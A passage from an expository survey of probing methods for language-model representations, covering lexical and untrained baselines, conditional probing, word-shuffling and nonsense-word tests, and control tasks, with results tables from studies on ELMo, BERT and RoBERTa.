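A most-frequent-label table becomes more accurate with more training data. On CCG supertags, Zhang and Bowman's table rose from 62.3% accuracy with 1% of the training data to 71.6% with all of it. The table has no entry for a word that is missing from the training sentences, whereas a probe on trained embeddings can use the word's similarity to words in those sentences. With 1% of the data, a probe on the embeddings of their largest bidirectional language model scored 67.5%. With all the data it scored 72.0%, hardly more than the table. Apparently, supertags can't be predicted much more accurately than this from the word alone, so most of the 21 points that the same model's contextual layers added must come from the surrounding words.

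The choice between these two baselines can change the conclusion. For part of speech with 1% of the data, the best contextual layer of that model scored 94.8%, 13 points above the table but only 5 above the embeddings. A researcher who used only the table would attribute to context 8 points that the word vectors already provide. Zhang and Bowman call the table an upper bound for the embedding layer, which is roughly true for random embeddings but not for trained ones.

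A tie with the input layer means only that the contextual layers made the property no easier for the probe to read. The network may still have learned something about the property, because training produced the input embeddings too. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sorted a transformer's input embeddings into clusters, inspected them by hand and found a range of semantic information.

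Comparisons with static vectors can also depend on the probe. Liétard and colleagues predicted the populations of cities from Word2Vec and from five contextual models. With a hidden-layer probe, Word2Vec had the lowest error reduction, 0.507, and the contextual models had 0.624 to 0.707. With a linear probe, Word2Vec had the highest, 0.628, and the best contextual model had 0.550. For city coordinates, Word2Vec did best with the hidden-layer probe and the larger BERT did best with the linear one. Neither result supports a general claim that contextual models encode more, or less, information about cities than static vectors do.

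*World Properties without World Models* (2026) checks published claims about what language models represent by replacing the models' activations with static word embeddings. It repeats three analyses on their original texts and a fourth with a matching procedure. Some of the original studies had tried to rule out a lexical explanation with keyword baselines, or with texts that never name the state being probed. Static embeddings pass these controls as well. For example, a story about an angry man may avoid the word "angry" but still contain "shouted" and "slammed". A probe on static embeddings can learn from such words even when a keyword list misses them.

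### Lexical and contextual scores in edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed comparison from the early years of contextual encoders. In its edge-probing tasks, the probe reads only the vectors of the words or phrases it labels, so any information it gets about the rest of the sentence must come through the encoder. For the lexical baseline, Tenney, Xia and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the encoder's context-free word vectors.

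They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. The table gives their results for ELMo and the larger BERT, using a learned weighted sum of all layers for the full score. (Rounding puts some of the ELMo gains off by 0.1.)

| Task | ELMo: lexical | Full | Gain | BERT-large: lexical | Full | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
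| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Grammatical relation of two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
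| The same, on hard pronouns (Winograd) | 54.3 | 53.5 | -0.8 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Properties of participants, first dataset | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Properties of participants, second dataset | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Relation between two things, e.g. cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

Tenney and colleagues conclude that context helps mainly with syntax and less with meaning. ELMo's results mostly fit this. Even its large gain on semantic roles comes chiefly from core roles, such as the doer of an action, which are closely tied to syntax. It gained 19.0 points on core roles and 8.8 on roles such as purpose and cause. But BERT-large, the strongest encoder in the study, gained as much on whether two phrases refer to the same thing as on grammatical relations, so the conclusion is less secure for that model.

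ELMo's gain of 6.3 points on part of speech is small, but it eliminates about two-thirds of the lexical baseline's errors. The change of -0.8 points on hard pronouns is too small to interpret, because the confidence intervals for that dataset are about ±3 points, or ±6 for BERT-large.

Gains over different baselines also can't be used to rank encoders. CoVe, an encoder trained on translation, takes GloVe vectors as its input. In predicting a phrase's type, it gained 25.4 points over its baseline, far more than ELMo did, but its score with context was still 3 points below ELMo's. CoVe's baseline was low, at 56.1, perhaps because GloVe treats each word as a unit, while ELMo's input layer processes letters and can use endings such as "-ing". Averaged over all tasks, ELMo scored 6.3 points higher than CoVe both with context and without it.

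### How far away the useful context is

A lexical baseline that uses only the labelled phrases is easy to beat when another word in the sentence suggests the label. In the relation task, for example, the word "caused" suggests cause and effect. Tenney and colleagues gave the lexical probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, which closed more than 70% of its 22-point gap to ELMo. Most of ELMo's gain therefore doesn't require encoding how the two things are related.

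They also added a small convolutional layer, which lets the probe combine the vectors of neighbouring words. With one neighbour on each side, this closed 72% of the average gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo. With two, it closed 79% and matched ELMo at identifying phrase types. The remaining gap was larger for tasks such as coreference, whose clues are often further away. On grammatical relations, ELMo scored only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the convolutional baselines' scores fell rapidly with distance.

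The window probe learns from the task's labels how to combine the neighbouring words. When it matches the accuracy of a probe on ELMo, the nearby words contain enough information to learn the task, but ELMo may still have combined them before any probe was trained on the labels. The comparison is more useful when the ELMo probe is more accurate, because then a short window and the same training labels were not enough to match it.

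### Why subtracting two scores can mislead

The gains above compare two separate probes, which works well if the contextual representation keeps everything the baseline contains. But layers can lose information about the word while adding information about its context. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the input token from each layer of language models. After an earlier low point, the token became somewhat easier to recover in later layers, then harder again near the end, where the training objective increasingly shapes the representations.

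*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a representation contains the part of speech only of words whose tag depends on context. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than one on plain word embeddings. Subtracting the embedding probe's accuracy from the representation probe's would give a negative result, even though the representation contains exactly what the embeddings lack.

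The difference can be zero, as a small example shows. Suppose a quarter of the tokens in a corpus are "dog", which is always a noun, a quarter are "eat", which is always a verb, and half are "walk", which is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. The baseline identifies the word. The layer under study contains a single number, which is 1 when "walk" is a noun, -1 when it is a verb, and 0 for the other two words.

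The loss on a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. It is 0 bits for a certain and correct answer and 1 bit for an even guess between two labels. The best possible losses are:

| Tokens | Share | Baseline alone | Layer alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "eat" | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "walk" | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss in bits | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

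The baseline and the layer each leave half a bit of uncertainty, so the plain difference between them is zero. Together they leave none, so the layer contributes half a bit that the baseline doesn't have. A linear probe can use both by adding a score for "dog", subtracting a score for "eat" and adding the layer's number.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues measure this contribution directly. For each token, let $B$ be the baseline vector, usually the input embedding, and $H$ the representation under study.

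1. Train a probe on $B$ and $H$ joined into one long vector, $[B;H]$.
2. Train another probe of the same kind on $[B;0]$, in which zeros replace $H$.
3. Measure both losses on held-out data and subtract:

$$\text{conditional gain} = L([B;0]) - L([B;H]).$$

The difference estimates how much the representation adds in a form that this kind of probe can use. Because both probes receive $B$, the difference does not depend on whether the representation repeats information that the baseline already provides. The zeros are a placeholder, and any other constant would work. Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different measure, the gain over a control function, which uses separate probes on the representation and on its reduced version, so Hewitt and colleagues group it with plain subtraction.

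Tenney and colleagues had already come close to this design. In one version of their experiments, they joined BERT's input embeddings to its top layer and compared the result with the embeddings alone. But they measured the difference in F1 and did not use it to follow a property across the layers.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on five tasks, with the input layer as the baseline. On ELMo, the plain gain for coarse part-of-speech tags was 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the first layer's advantage over the second therefore disappears once the probe can read the word from the input layer. This partly answers the question Hewitt and Liang left open about why the first layer is better for tagging.

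The effect was clearer in the 12-layer version of RoBERTa. The next table uses their losses for the same tags.

| Layer | Loss, layer alone | Loss with input layer added | Plain gain | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 0.336 | 0.335 | | |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Between layers 4 and 12 of RoBERTa, the plain gain falls by a fifth (accuracy drops from 97.6% to 96.9%), but the conditional gain falls by only 3% (97.7% to 97.5%). The information lost is mostly information that the input layer already had, and almost all of the information that depends on context remains. The plain gain alone would make it look as if RoBERTa discards grammar in its upper layers.

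The correction mattered less for other properties. For grammatical relations, adding the input layer reduced the rise in loss between layers 4 and 12 from 0.119 to 0.089 bits. For named entities and sentiment, it didn't change the pattern across layers.

Conditional gains of a few thousandths of a bit are probably noise, because real probes have limited data and imperfect training. For sentiment, the loss at layer 4 was 0.545 bits without the input layer and 0.549 with it, even though in theory an extra input can't increase the loss, because the probe can ignore it.

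A conditional gain also doesn't always come from context. A layer could improve a linear probe's accuracy without using any other word, by transforming a word's own vector so that its label is easier to predict. One remedy is to use word identity as the baseline, with a separate input for every word type. A linear probe can then assign any label to any word it has seen, so a layer that only transforms the word's own vector adds nothing for those words.

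Nor are conditional gains comparable across datasets, as Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found with small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. The transformers had to infer how much the true effects varied between studies, which the input doesn't state. Garg probed for the combined precision of the studies, with their reported sampling variances as the baseline. Adding the hidden state raised $R^2$ by 0.58 on familiar data but by only 0.31 on data in which sampling error dominated. That looks like a worse representation. However, the most that the full input could add to the baseline had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33. Garg therefore divides one by the other:

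$$\frac{R^2_{B,H} - R^2_B}{R^2_{\text{full input}} - R^2_B}.$$

The hidden state supplied about 95% of the available improvement on both datasets. For ordinary text nobody knows the best achievable score, so a researcher has to estimate it, for instance by training a separate model on the task. An estimate that is too low makes the representation look better than it is.

### Baselines that are too weak

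Subword splitting can put an input-layer baseline at a disadvantage. Tenney and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer that splits "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples". If a probe reads only the last piece, the baseline receives just the embedding of "pples", while a contextual layer may already have combined the two pieces. The contextual layer's gain over the baseline would then come from recognising the word, not from the sentence around it. Tenney and colleagues let their probe combine all the pieces of a phrase, and Hewitt and colleagues average them, which loses their order.

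Running the word through the encoder by itself avoids this problem. *Where meaning lives* (2026) does this in ten language models and compares the resulting vectors with vectors for the word in a template and vectors averaged over 50 contexts. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also removes the surrounding sentence and reports lower accuracy without it on all four tasks it checked. With this baseline, the network can still assemble the word and transform its vector without using the sentence. But language models rarely process a word with no text around it, so its vectors may be unusual, which could make the baseline too weak in a different way.

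Unfamiliar words cause a similar imbalance. Zhang and Bowman treated all words outside a vocabulary of 50,000 as one unknown word, so their table had to give them all the same tag. Their networks had the same restriction, so the comparison is fair. If the same table were compared with ELMo, which builds its word vectors from letters, some of ELMo's lead would come from spelling. A fastText baseline would be fairer, since it also uses letter sequences and can produce a vector for a new word.

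A baseline for a property of a whole text must use the whole text. *What are They Thinking?* probes Llama-3-8B for concepts such as ambition. At the input layer, probes on the last token alone had accuracy close to 50%, as expected, because that token's embedding contains nothing about the preceding words. A probe on the average of all the input embeddings reached 87% for ambition. Almost any contextual layer would look impressive compared with the last token's embedding. The average is the better baseline, even for a probe that uses only the last token, because it shows how well the words predict the property without contextual processing.

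The two probes should also have similar capacity. Joining BERT's top layer to its embeddings doubles the length of the vector, which gives the probe more capacity to memorise. Tenney and colleagues reduce every vector to 256 numbers before the main part of the probe, although the reduction step has more weights for longer vectors. In conditional probing, the zeros make the inputs equally long but contain nothing the probe can use. A stricter comparison would replace $H$ with the same word's vector from another sentence, which has the right length and identifies the word but comes from the wrong context.

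Replacing the joined vectors with a weighted sum of all layers raised BERT-large's average score from 84.2 to 87.3, a change larger than its 2.9-point lead over ELMo. A researcher who tries several such designs, or picks the best of 12 layers, should search the baseline probe's settings just as thoroughly.

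## Tests that scramble word order or replace words

A lexical baseline removes a word's entire context. Researchers can also keep the context but disrupt either the order of the words or their meanings. They can do this in three ways, and a score that stays high means something different in each case.

| Manipulation | Text the encoder learned from | Text in the test | What a surviving score suggests |
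|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the input | Ordinary | Shuffled | The score doesn't depend on the order of the words in the test sentences |
| Shuffled pretraining | Shuffled | Ordinary | The encoder didn't need ordered text in pretraining to support this score |
| Replacing words | Ordinary | Grammatical nonsense | The score doesn't depend on what the words mean or which words usually occur together |

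A score that falls is harder to interpret, because the altered text may simply be unfamiliar to the encoder or the probe.

### Shuffling the input

Anyone who sees the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion" can guess who chopped what. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) use this example in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* to show that word order is often redundant. They therefore probed BERT and GPT-2 for grammatical role on sentences where the words alone don't determine it. The vectors mostly reflected the word itself in early layers, but in later layers word order was crucial for words in unusual roles, such as an onion that does the chopping. A test that shuffles ordinary sentences could easily miss this effect, because few of them depend on order in this way.

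A model may also be able to restore the original order of shuffled words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) shuffled the inputs of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and performance dropped on nearly all the tasks. When a language model first arranged the shuffled words in their most likely order, performance dropped little or not at all.

Part of the drop in accuracy on shuffled sentences can come from training only on ordinary ones. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, measured this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, which means that they continued training the whole network on each task instead of fitting a probe to frozen vectors. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 86.1% on ordinary test sentences and 68.1% on shuffled ones. When they shuffled the fine-tuning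 sentences as well, it was 80.0%. Two-thirds of the drop therefore came from unfamiliarity with shuffled text. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 62.2%, and shuffling the fine-tuning sentences raised it only to 65.2%. Probing studies that shuffle the input should likewise train a second probe on shuffled sentences.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) applies input shuffling to newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models still correctly answered 62% to 90% of the questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when the words of their reasoning were shuffled. They answered at most 2.7% correctly when those words were replaced with random ones. The paper concludes that extracting an answer hardly depends on word order. But extracting an answer is a narrow ability. If the reasoning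 states the answer, the model only has to find the right number among the shuffled words, and random replacement usually removes that number.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

In their main experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained the 12-layer version of RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of shuffled text from books and Wikipedia. In the strongest within-sentence shuffle, no word kept its original position. In the milder ones, they kept random runs of two, three or four words intact and shuffled these runs together with the leftover words.

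Shuffling runs of four words can change a short sentence very little. Suppose the procedure joins "chef quickly chopped the" into one unit in "the chef quickly chopped the onion". That leaves three units, and only two orders move all of them, "onion the chef quickly chopped the" and "chef quickly chopped the onion the". In both, five of the six words are still in their original sequence.

Sinha and colleagues trained a model on each shuffled corpus and one on the original text. For another model, they drew words at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency, which removes information about which words occur together. They also trained a model on ordinary text but left out position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in RoBERTa. They trained each model three times with different random seeds.

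The table gives accuracy for four of the models. For the dependency probes, accuracy is the share of words whose parent the probe identified correctly.

| Test | Natural order | Runs of four shuffled | Single words shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 85.6 |
| Fine-tuning: MNLI | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
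| Fine-tuning: PAWS | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Dependency probe with hidden layers | 87.0 | 85.6 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Dependency probe, linear | 66.5 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Probe for the main verb's tense | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Probe for two swapped words | 81.8 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Verb agreement, no probe | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

On the fine-tuning tasks scored by accuracy, the single-word model averaged only 3.3 points behind the natural-order model, while the random-word model was 18 points behind. Sinha and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's success on such tasks comes largely from statistics about which words occur together, rather than from grammar learned in pretraining.

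On the dependency probes, however, the single-word model scored 79.4%, slightly below the 80.1% of a model that had never seen a real sentence. Knowing which words occur together gave the single-word model no advantage. The probes probably learned much of the task from their own training sentences, which were in ordinary order. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the probe with a full parser, the natural-order model scored 95.4%, the single-word model 95.9% and the random-word model 95.8%. They suspect that the parser did most of the learning itself.

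Comparing the two shuffled models helps separate the sources of information in the other probing tasks. Training on sentences with shuffled words didn't affect the probe for tense, but training on randomly drawn words lowered its accuracy by 19 points, so the relevant information was in which words occur together. For detecting two swapped words, the model trained on shuffled sentences was hardly better than the one trained on random words, so that task depends on having learned from ordered text.

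The agreement test uses no trained probe, but hides a verb and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the correct singular or plural form, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The model trained on runs of four scored 24 points below the natural-order model, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the dependency probes. Sinha and colleagues infer that such tests expose syntactic failures that trained probes miss. However, the shuffled models had learned to fill gaps in scrambled sentences and often gave both verb forms tiny probabilities. The agreement test therefore measures a model's predictions, which may not reflect all the information in its vectors.

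Recent studies have extended shuffled training to newer models, though not always with probes. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) uses GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 to study how well models learn reordered versions of English. It measures perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well. Low perplexity on a shuffled language would mean the model had learned the language's statistics, but not that a probe could find ordinary syntax in the model's vectors.

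### Word order that survives shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, reply that the shuffled corpora still contained information about word order. Some of it remained because Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before RoBERTa split the rare ones into pieces. The pieces "pinea" and "pples", for example, stayed next to each other and in the right order. A model can learn from such cases that neighbouring positions belong together.

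To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences and compared the position embeddings they learned. Shuffling before the split left clearer traces of the distance between positions, but the embeddings still had some structure when the shuffling came after it.

Some word pairs also survive by chance. If all orders of $N$ different words are equally likely, each of the $N-1$ neighbouring pairs stays together in the right order with probability $1/N$. The expected number of surviving pairs is

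$$\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is close to one for a sentence of any length. That is a fifth of the pairs in a five-word sentence, but only 4% in a sentence of 25 words. Short sentences therefore leak the most.

Sentence length is a subtler source of position information. Some words are more common in short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", so they carry information about where the sentence ends. Ravishankar and colleagues removed the link between words and sentence length by shuffling tokens across the whole corpus while keeping the sentence lengths, and the structure in the position embeddings disappeared. It returned when they drew words for short and long sentences from different distributions.

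Sinha and colleagues had checked another possible leak. They had used the same random seed for every sentence, which could rearrange all sentences of the same length in the same way and make the original order easier to recover. They retrained the single-word model with varied seeds, and most scores barely changed. On PAWS, the retrained model scored slightly higher, at 92.0%, so the fixed seed can't explain the original score.

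Ravishankar and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict, from two words' vectors, which word came first in an ordinary sentence. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 80.4% for the natural-order model, 71.8% for the single-word model and 50.2% for the model without position embeddings. They take this as evidence that the shuffled model contains substantial information about the original order. But RoBERTa receives each token's position as part of its input, so a probe could use that position even if the encoder had learned nothing about natural word order. A fairer baseline would be an untrained RoBERTa with position embeddings, since a model without them can't represent the order of any sentence. The experiments with small models are better evidence of a leak because they change only the training text.

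### Tasks on which shuffled models fail

Ravishankar and colleagues then fine-tuned Sinha and colleagues' models on harder tasks. The gap was small on some, but on others it was much larger than on GLUE.

| Task | Natural order | Single words shuffled | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
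| Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Resolving pronouns, filtered examples (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| Filling a gap using a news passage (ReCoRD, F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who did the explaining to decide who "he" is, and only the word order shows that. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, pretraining on text with shuffled word order removed more than half of the natural-order model's advantage over chance. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve through simple cues, which probably made word order more important.

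Dependency probes show a similar split within one task. Ravishankar and colleagues used Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe and sorted the results by the distance between a word and its parent. The single-word model came closest to the natural-order model when the two were adjacent. It may have learned something about neighbouring positions, perhaps from the pieces of split words.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) probes the single-word model again and reports a far lower score. Its probes recovered at most 9.3% of the links between words, compared with 81.5% for BERT. Sinha and colleagues' linear probe found the correct parent for 57% of words. The measures differ slightly, since the newer study ignores the direction of a link. But a random tree over 20 words contains any given link with probability $2/20$, or 10%, so the newer study's probes apparently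 found no syntax. Even linking each word to the next should do better than that in English. A difference this large suggests that the two kinds of probe use word positions very differently, or that one of the experiments had a technical problem. Until someone explains it, neither number is a safe estimate of how much syntax the shuffled model represents.

### What follows from a good score after shuffled pretraining

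A good task score from a model that never saw word order suggests that either the task doesn't need order or order leaked into the pretraining text, but each step of this inference has weaknesses.

Ravishankar and colleagues show that the first premise, that the model never saw word order, is false for the models in question. It is less clear how much the leaks matter, because the small models they trained with shuffling after the split were not suitable for fine-tuning. These experiments therefore can't measure how far the leaks raised scores on real tasks. The random-word model suggests that intact words aren't enough for a high score. It was trained on whole words and multi-word names, so their pieces stayed in order, yet it scored 58.6% on PAWS, barely above the 56.6% of an untrained network.

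Whether a model scores well depends on what it is compared with. The single-word model's dependency scores are high compared with guessing, but no higher than the random-word model's. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found only slight differences when testing the shuffled models on word analogies, apparently even for the model trained on text shuffled across the whole corpus. We can't learn much about word order from a test on which that model scores about as well as the natural-order one.

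The conclusion also overlooks the possibility that the model learns to use word order after pretraining. Fine-tuning and probing normally use ordinary sentences. Position embeddings pass on the order of those sentences, and the classifier can learn from its labels how order relates to the answer. On PAWS, a task that needs word order, the single-word model learned to use much of it during fine-tuning. It scored 89.7% on ordinary test sentences after ordinary fine-tuning, but 73.3% on them after fine-tuning on shuffled sentences.

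A model might also reconstruct the usual order from the words, as the work on iterative shuffling suggests. Sinha and colleagues respond that this would recover only the most likely order, whereas syntax concerns the actual one. For "the onion chopped the chef", the most likely order is "the chef chopped the onion", which reverses the meaning.

To decide between the explanations, a researcher can start by shuffling the words in both the training and test sentences of the probe or fine-tuned model. If the score stays about the same, the task doesn't need word order. Shuffling lowered the single-word model's accuracy by only 2.8 points on MNLI, from 82.6% to 79.8%, but by more than 26 points on PAWS.

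If the task does need word order, the next step would be to pretrain a full-sized model on text shuffled after it is split into subword tokens, with a new rearrangement for each sentence. A lower score than the original shuffled model's would be evidence that the original had leaked order information. Shuffling words across sentences would also remove the sentence-length cue, but it damages information about which words occur together. Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled words within blocks of up to 512 tokens. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 82.6% to 77.6%, which could be due to the loss of either the length cue or the co-occurrence information.

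Reducing the amount of labelled data tests whether the model learned to use word order after pretraining. Sinha and colleagues tested this with description length, which was always shortest for the model pretrained on natural word order. On PAWS, that model's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as the shuffled models were trained on more examples.

The results of these tests may differ between languages. In Finnish and Turkish, case endings often mark the subject and object, so word order matters less for identifying them than in English. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tests two multilingual models in five languages. It scrambles word order and replaces words with their dictionary forms, which removes the endings.

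### Replacing words with nonsense

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) does the reverse of shuffling by keeping the syntax and changing the words. It replaces the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank with invented words of the same grammatical form. "The chef chopped the onion" might become "the blick stramped the frome". The paper calls these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The correct syntax tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

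The large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa were tested with two probes trained on ordinary sentences. The structural probe learns to transform the word vectors linearly so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the syntax tree. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of distances but is trained to get the whole tree right.

Every score was lower on the nonsense sentences. The share of links the perceptron probe recovered dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though BERT still beat a baseline of static word vectors combined with position embeddings by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, one baseline ignores the words and guesses the most common tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over that baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 in rank correlation, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584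 from linking each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, and that probing results may have overestimated how much syntax BERT encodes. They don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the probes weren't trained on nonsense sentences. A fairer test would include such sentences in the training data, but the 1,361 invented words available were too few.

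Subword splitting is another possible reason for the drop. Tokenizers usually split invented words, and the probes used only the vector of a split word's first piece. In BERT and RoBERTa, that vector can still contain information about an ending such as "-ed" or "-s" from a later piece. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its first vector contains no information about an ending in a later piece. This may explain part of GPT-2's poor result, and averaging the pieces' vectors would have reduced the problem.

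*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles real nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among positions with the same detailed part-of-speech tag. This breaks up familiar combinations without requiring invented words, and it could produce enough nonsense to train a probe. But real words keep some clues to their syntax. For instance, a probe could still use the fact that "devour" normally takes an object.

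Evidence from larger models is mixed. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Word predictability hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply as the distance between related words grew. The researchers suggest that such probes should handle nonsense better than long-range links. But an unexpected word in a real sentence still has a meaning that may fit its neighbours, so their result doesn't replace a test on nonsense. Distance can't explain the drop Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found, because both versions of their sentences have the same trees and distances.

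*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence that some grammatical processing doesn't depend on familiar words. It compares language models' performance on rules based on sentence structure with their performance on artificial rules based on word position. When the sentences used invented words, the models still did better on the structural rules, but by a smaller margin. The neurons that mattered for these sentences also overlapped substantially with those that mattered for English. The study tested the neurons' role by disabling them and measuring the models' performance, so this result doesn't depend on what a probe can learn.

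### Wrong word forms and unrelated pairs

Researchers can also use altered sentences to correct a method, not just to test it. In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that track grammatical relations. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that determines how much each word draws on every other word. A head that tracks subjects, for example, should link a verb to its subject more strongly than to most other words.

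Ma and colleagues' random-word-substitution control changes the form of one word in a subject-verb pair, such as "introduced" to "introduction", which makes the sentence ungrammatical. Their random-label-matching control keeps the sentence unchanged but pairs the verb with an unrelated word and labels that pair as subject and verb. This second control doesn't assign a fixed label to each word type, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task. Ma and colleagues lowered the ranking of attention heads that scored well on these false examples.

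The table gives their results for BERT when they ranked heads by raw attention. A prediction counts as correct if the target word is among the head's top three choices, and the scores are averages over the five highest-ranked heads for each of five relations.

| Test examples | No control | Random control based on Hewitt and Liang's | Both new controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 54.0 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
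| Correct pairs that rarely occur together | 41.4 | 38.0 | 45.2 |
| Wrong word form (lower is better) | 67.8 | 64.1 | 53.4 |
| Unrelated pairs (lower is better) | 18.2 | 14.1 | 10.2 |

The improvements in the last two rows are unsurprising, because Ma and colleagues chose the heads partly by their low scores on such examples. The result for rare pairs is more informative, since a head can't find those by relying on familiar combinations. Across four ranking methods, the new controls raised the score on rare pairs by an average of 9.2 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa, although one method accounts for half of BERT's gain. The rankings also became more consistent across sentences of different lengths and complexity.

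Even with both controls, the selected heads linked the wrong word forms almost as often as the correct pairs (53.4% against 55.0%). The heads may still be responding to familiar word combinations. But a person who reads "members introduction legislation" also understands which word should have been the verb, so linking the two words isn't clearly a mistake. Ma and colleagues tested only attention-based methods and leave open whether the controls would help with other kinds of probing. The equivalent for a trained probe would be to add the wrong word forms to its test set and check whether it still predicts a subject.

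## When selectivity and the untrained encoder disagree

Selectivity and an untrained encoder can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. The clearest case is in Hewitt and Liang's study. Earlier work had found that part-of-speech probes are more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained encoder, a recurrent network with random weights that reads ELMo's trained input vectors.

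The table gives accuracy on the real tags, accuracy on the control task (their difference from the published selectivity) and selectivity.

| Representation | Linear probe: real | Control | Selectivity | One hidden layer: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
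| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is only 0.3 points more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained encoder, and a probe with a hidden layer is 0.1 points less accurate. Yet the second layer has the highest selectivity of the three representations with both probes.

Hewitt and Liang explain this through word identity, which is a strong clue to a word's tag. Control accuracy suggests that words are easiest to recover from the untrained encoder and hardest to recover from ELMo's second layer. A probe on the untrained encoder can therefore rely heavily on word identity. A probe on the second layer has less access to word identity but tags just as well, so Hewitt and Liang infer that it uses something the network learned in training. On this account, probes on the first layer may be more accurate than probes on the second only because words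 are easier to recover from the first layer.

Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the control task. The second layer's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than the untrained encoder's, and 10.5 of those points come from lower accuracy on random tags. It is also 5.4 points higher than the first layer's, because accuracy is 6.0 points lower on random tags but only 0.6 points lower on real ones.

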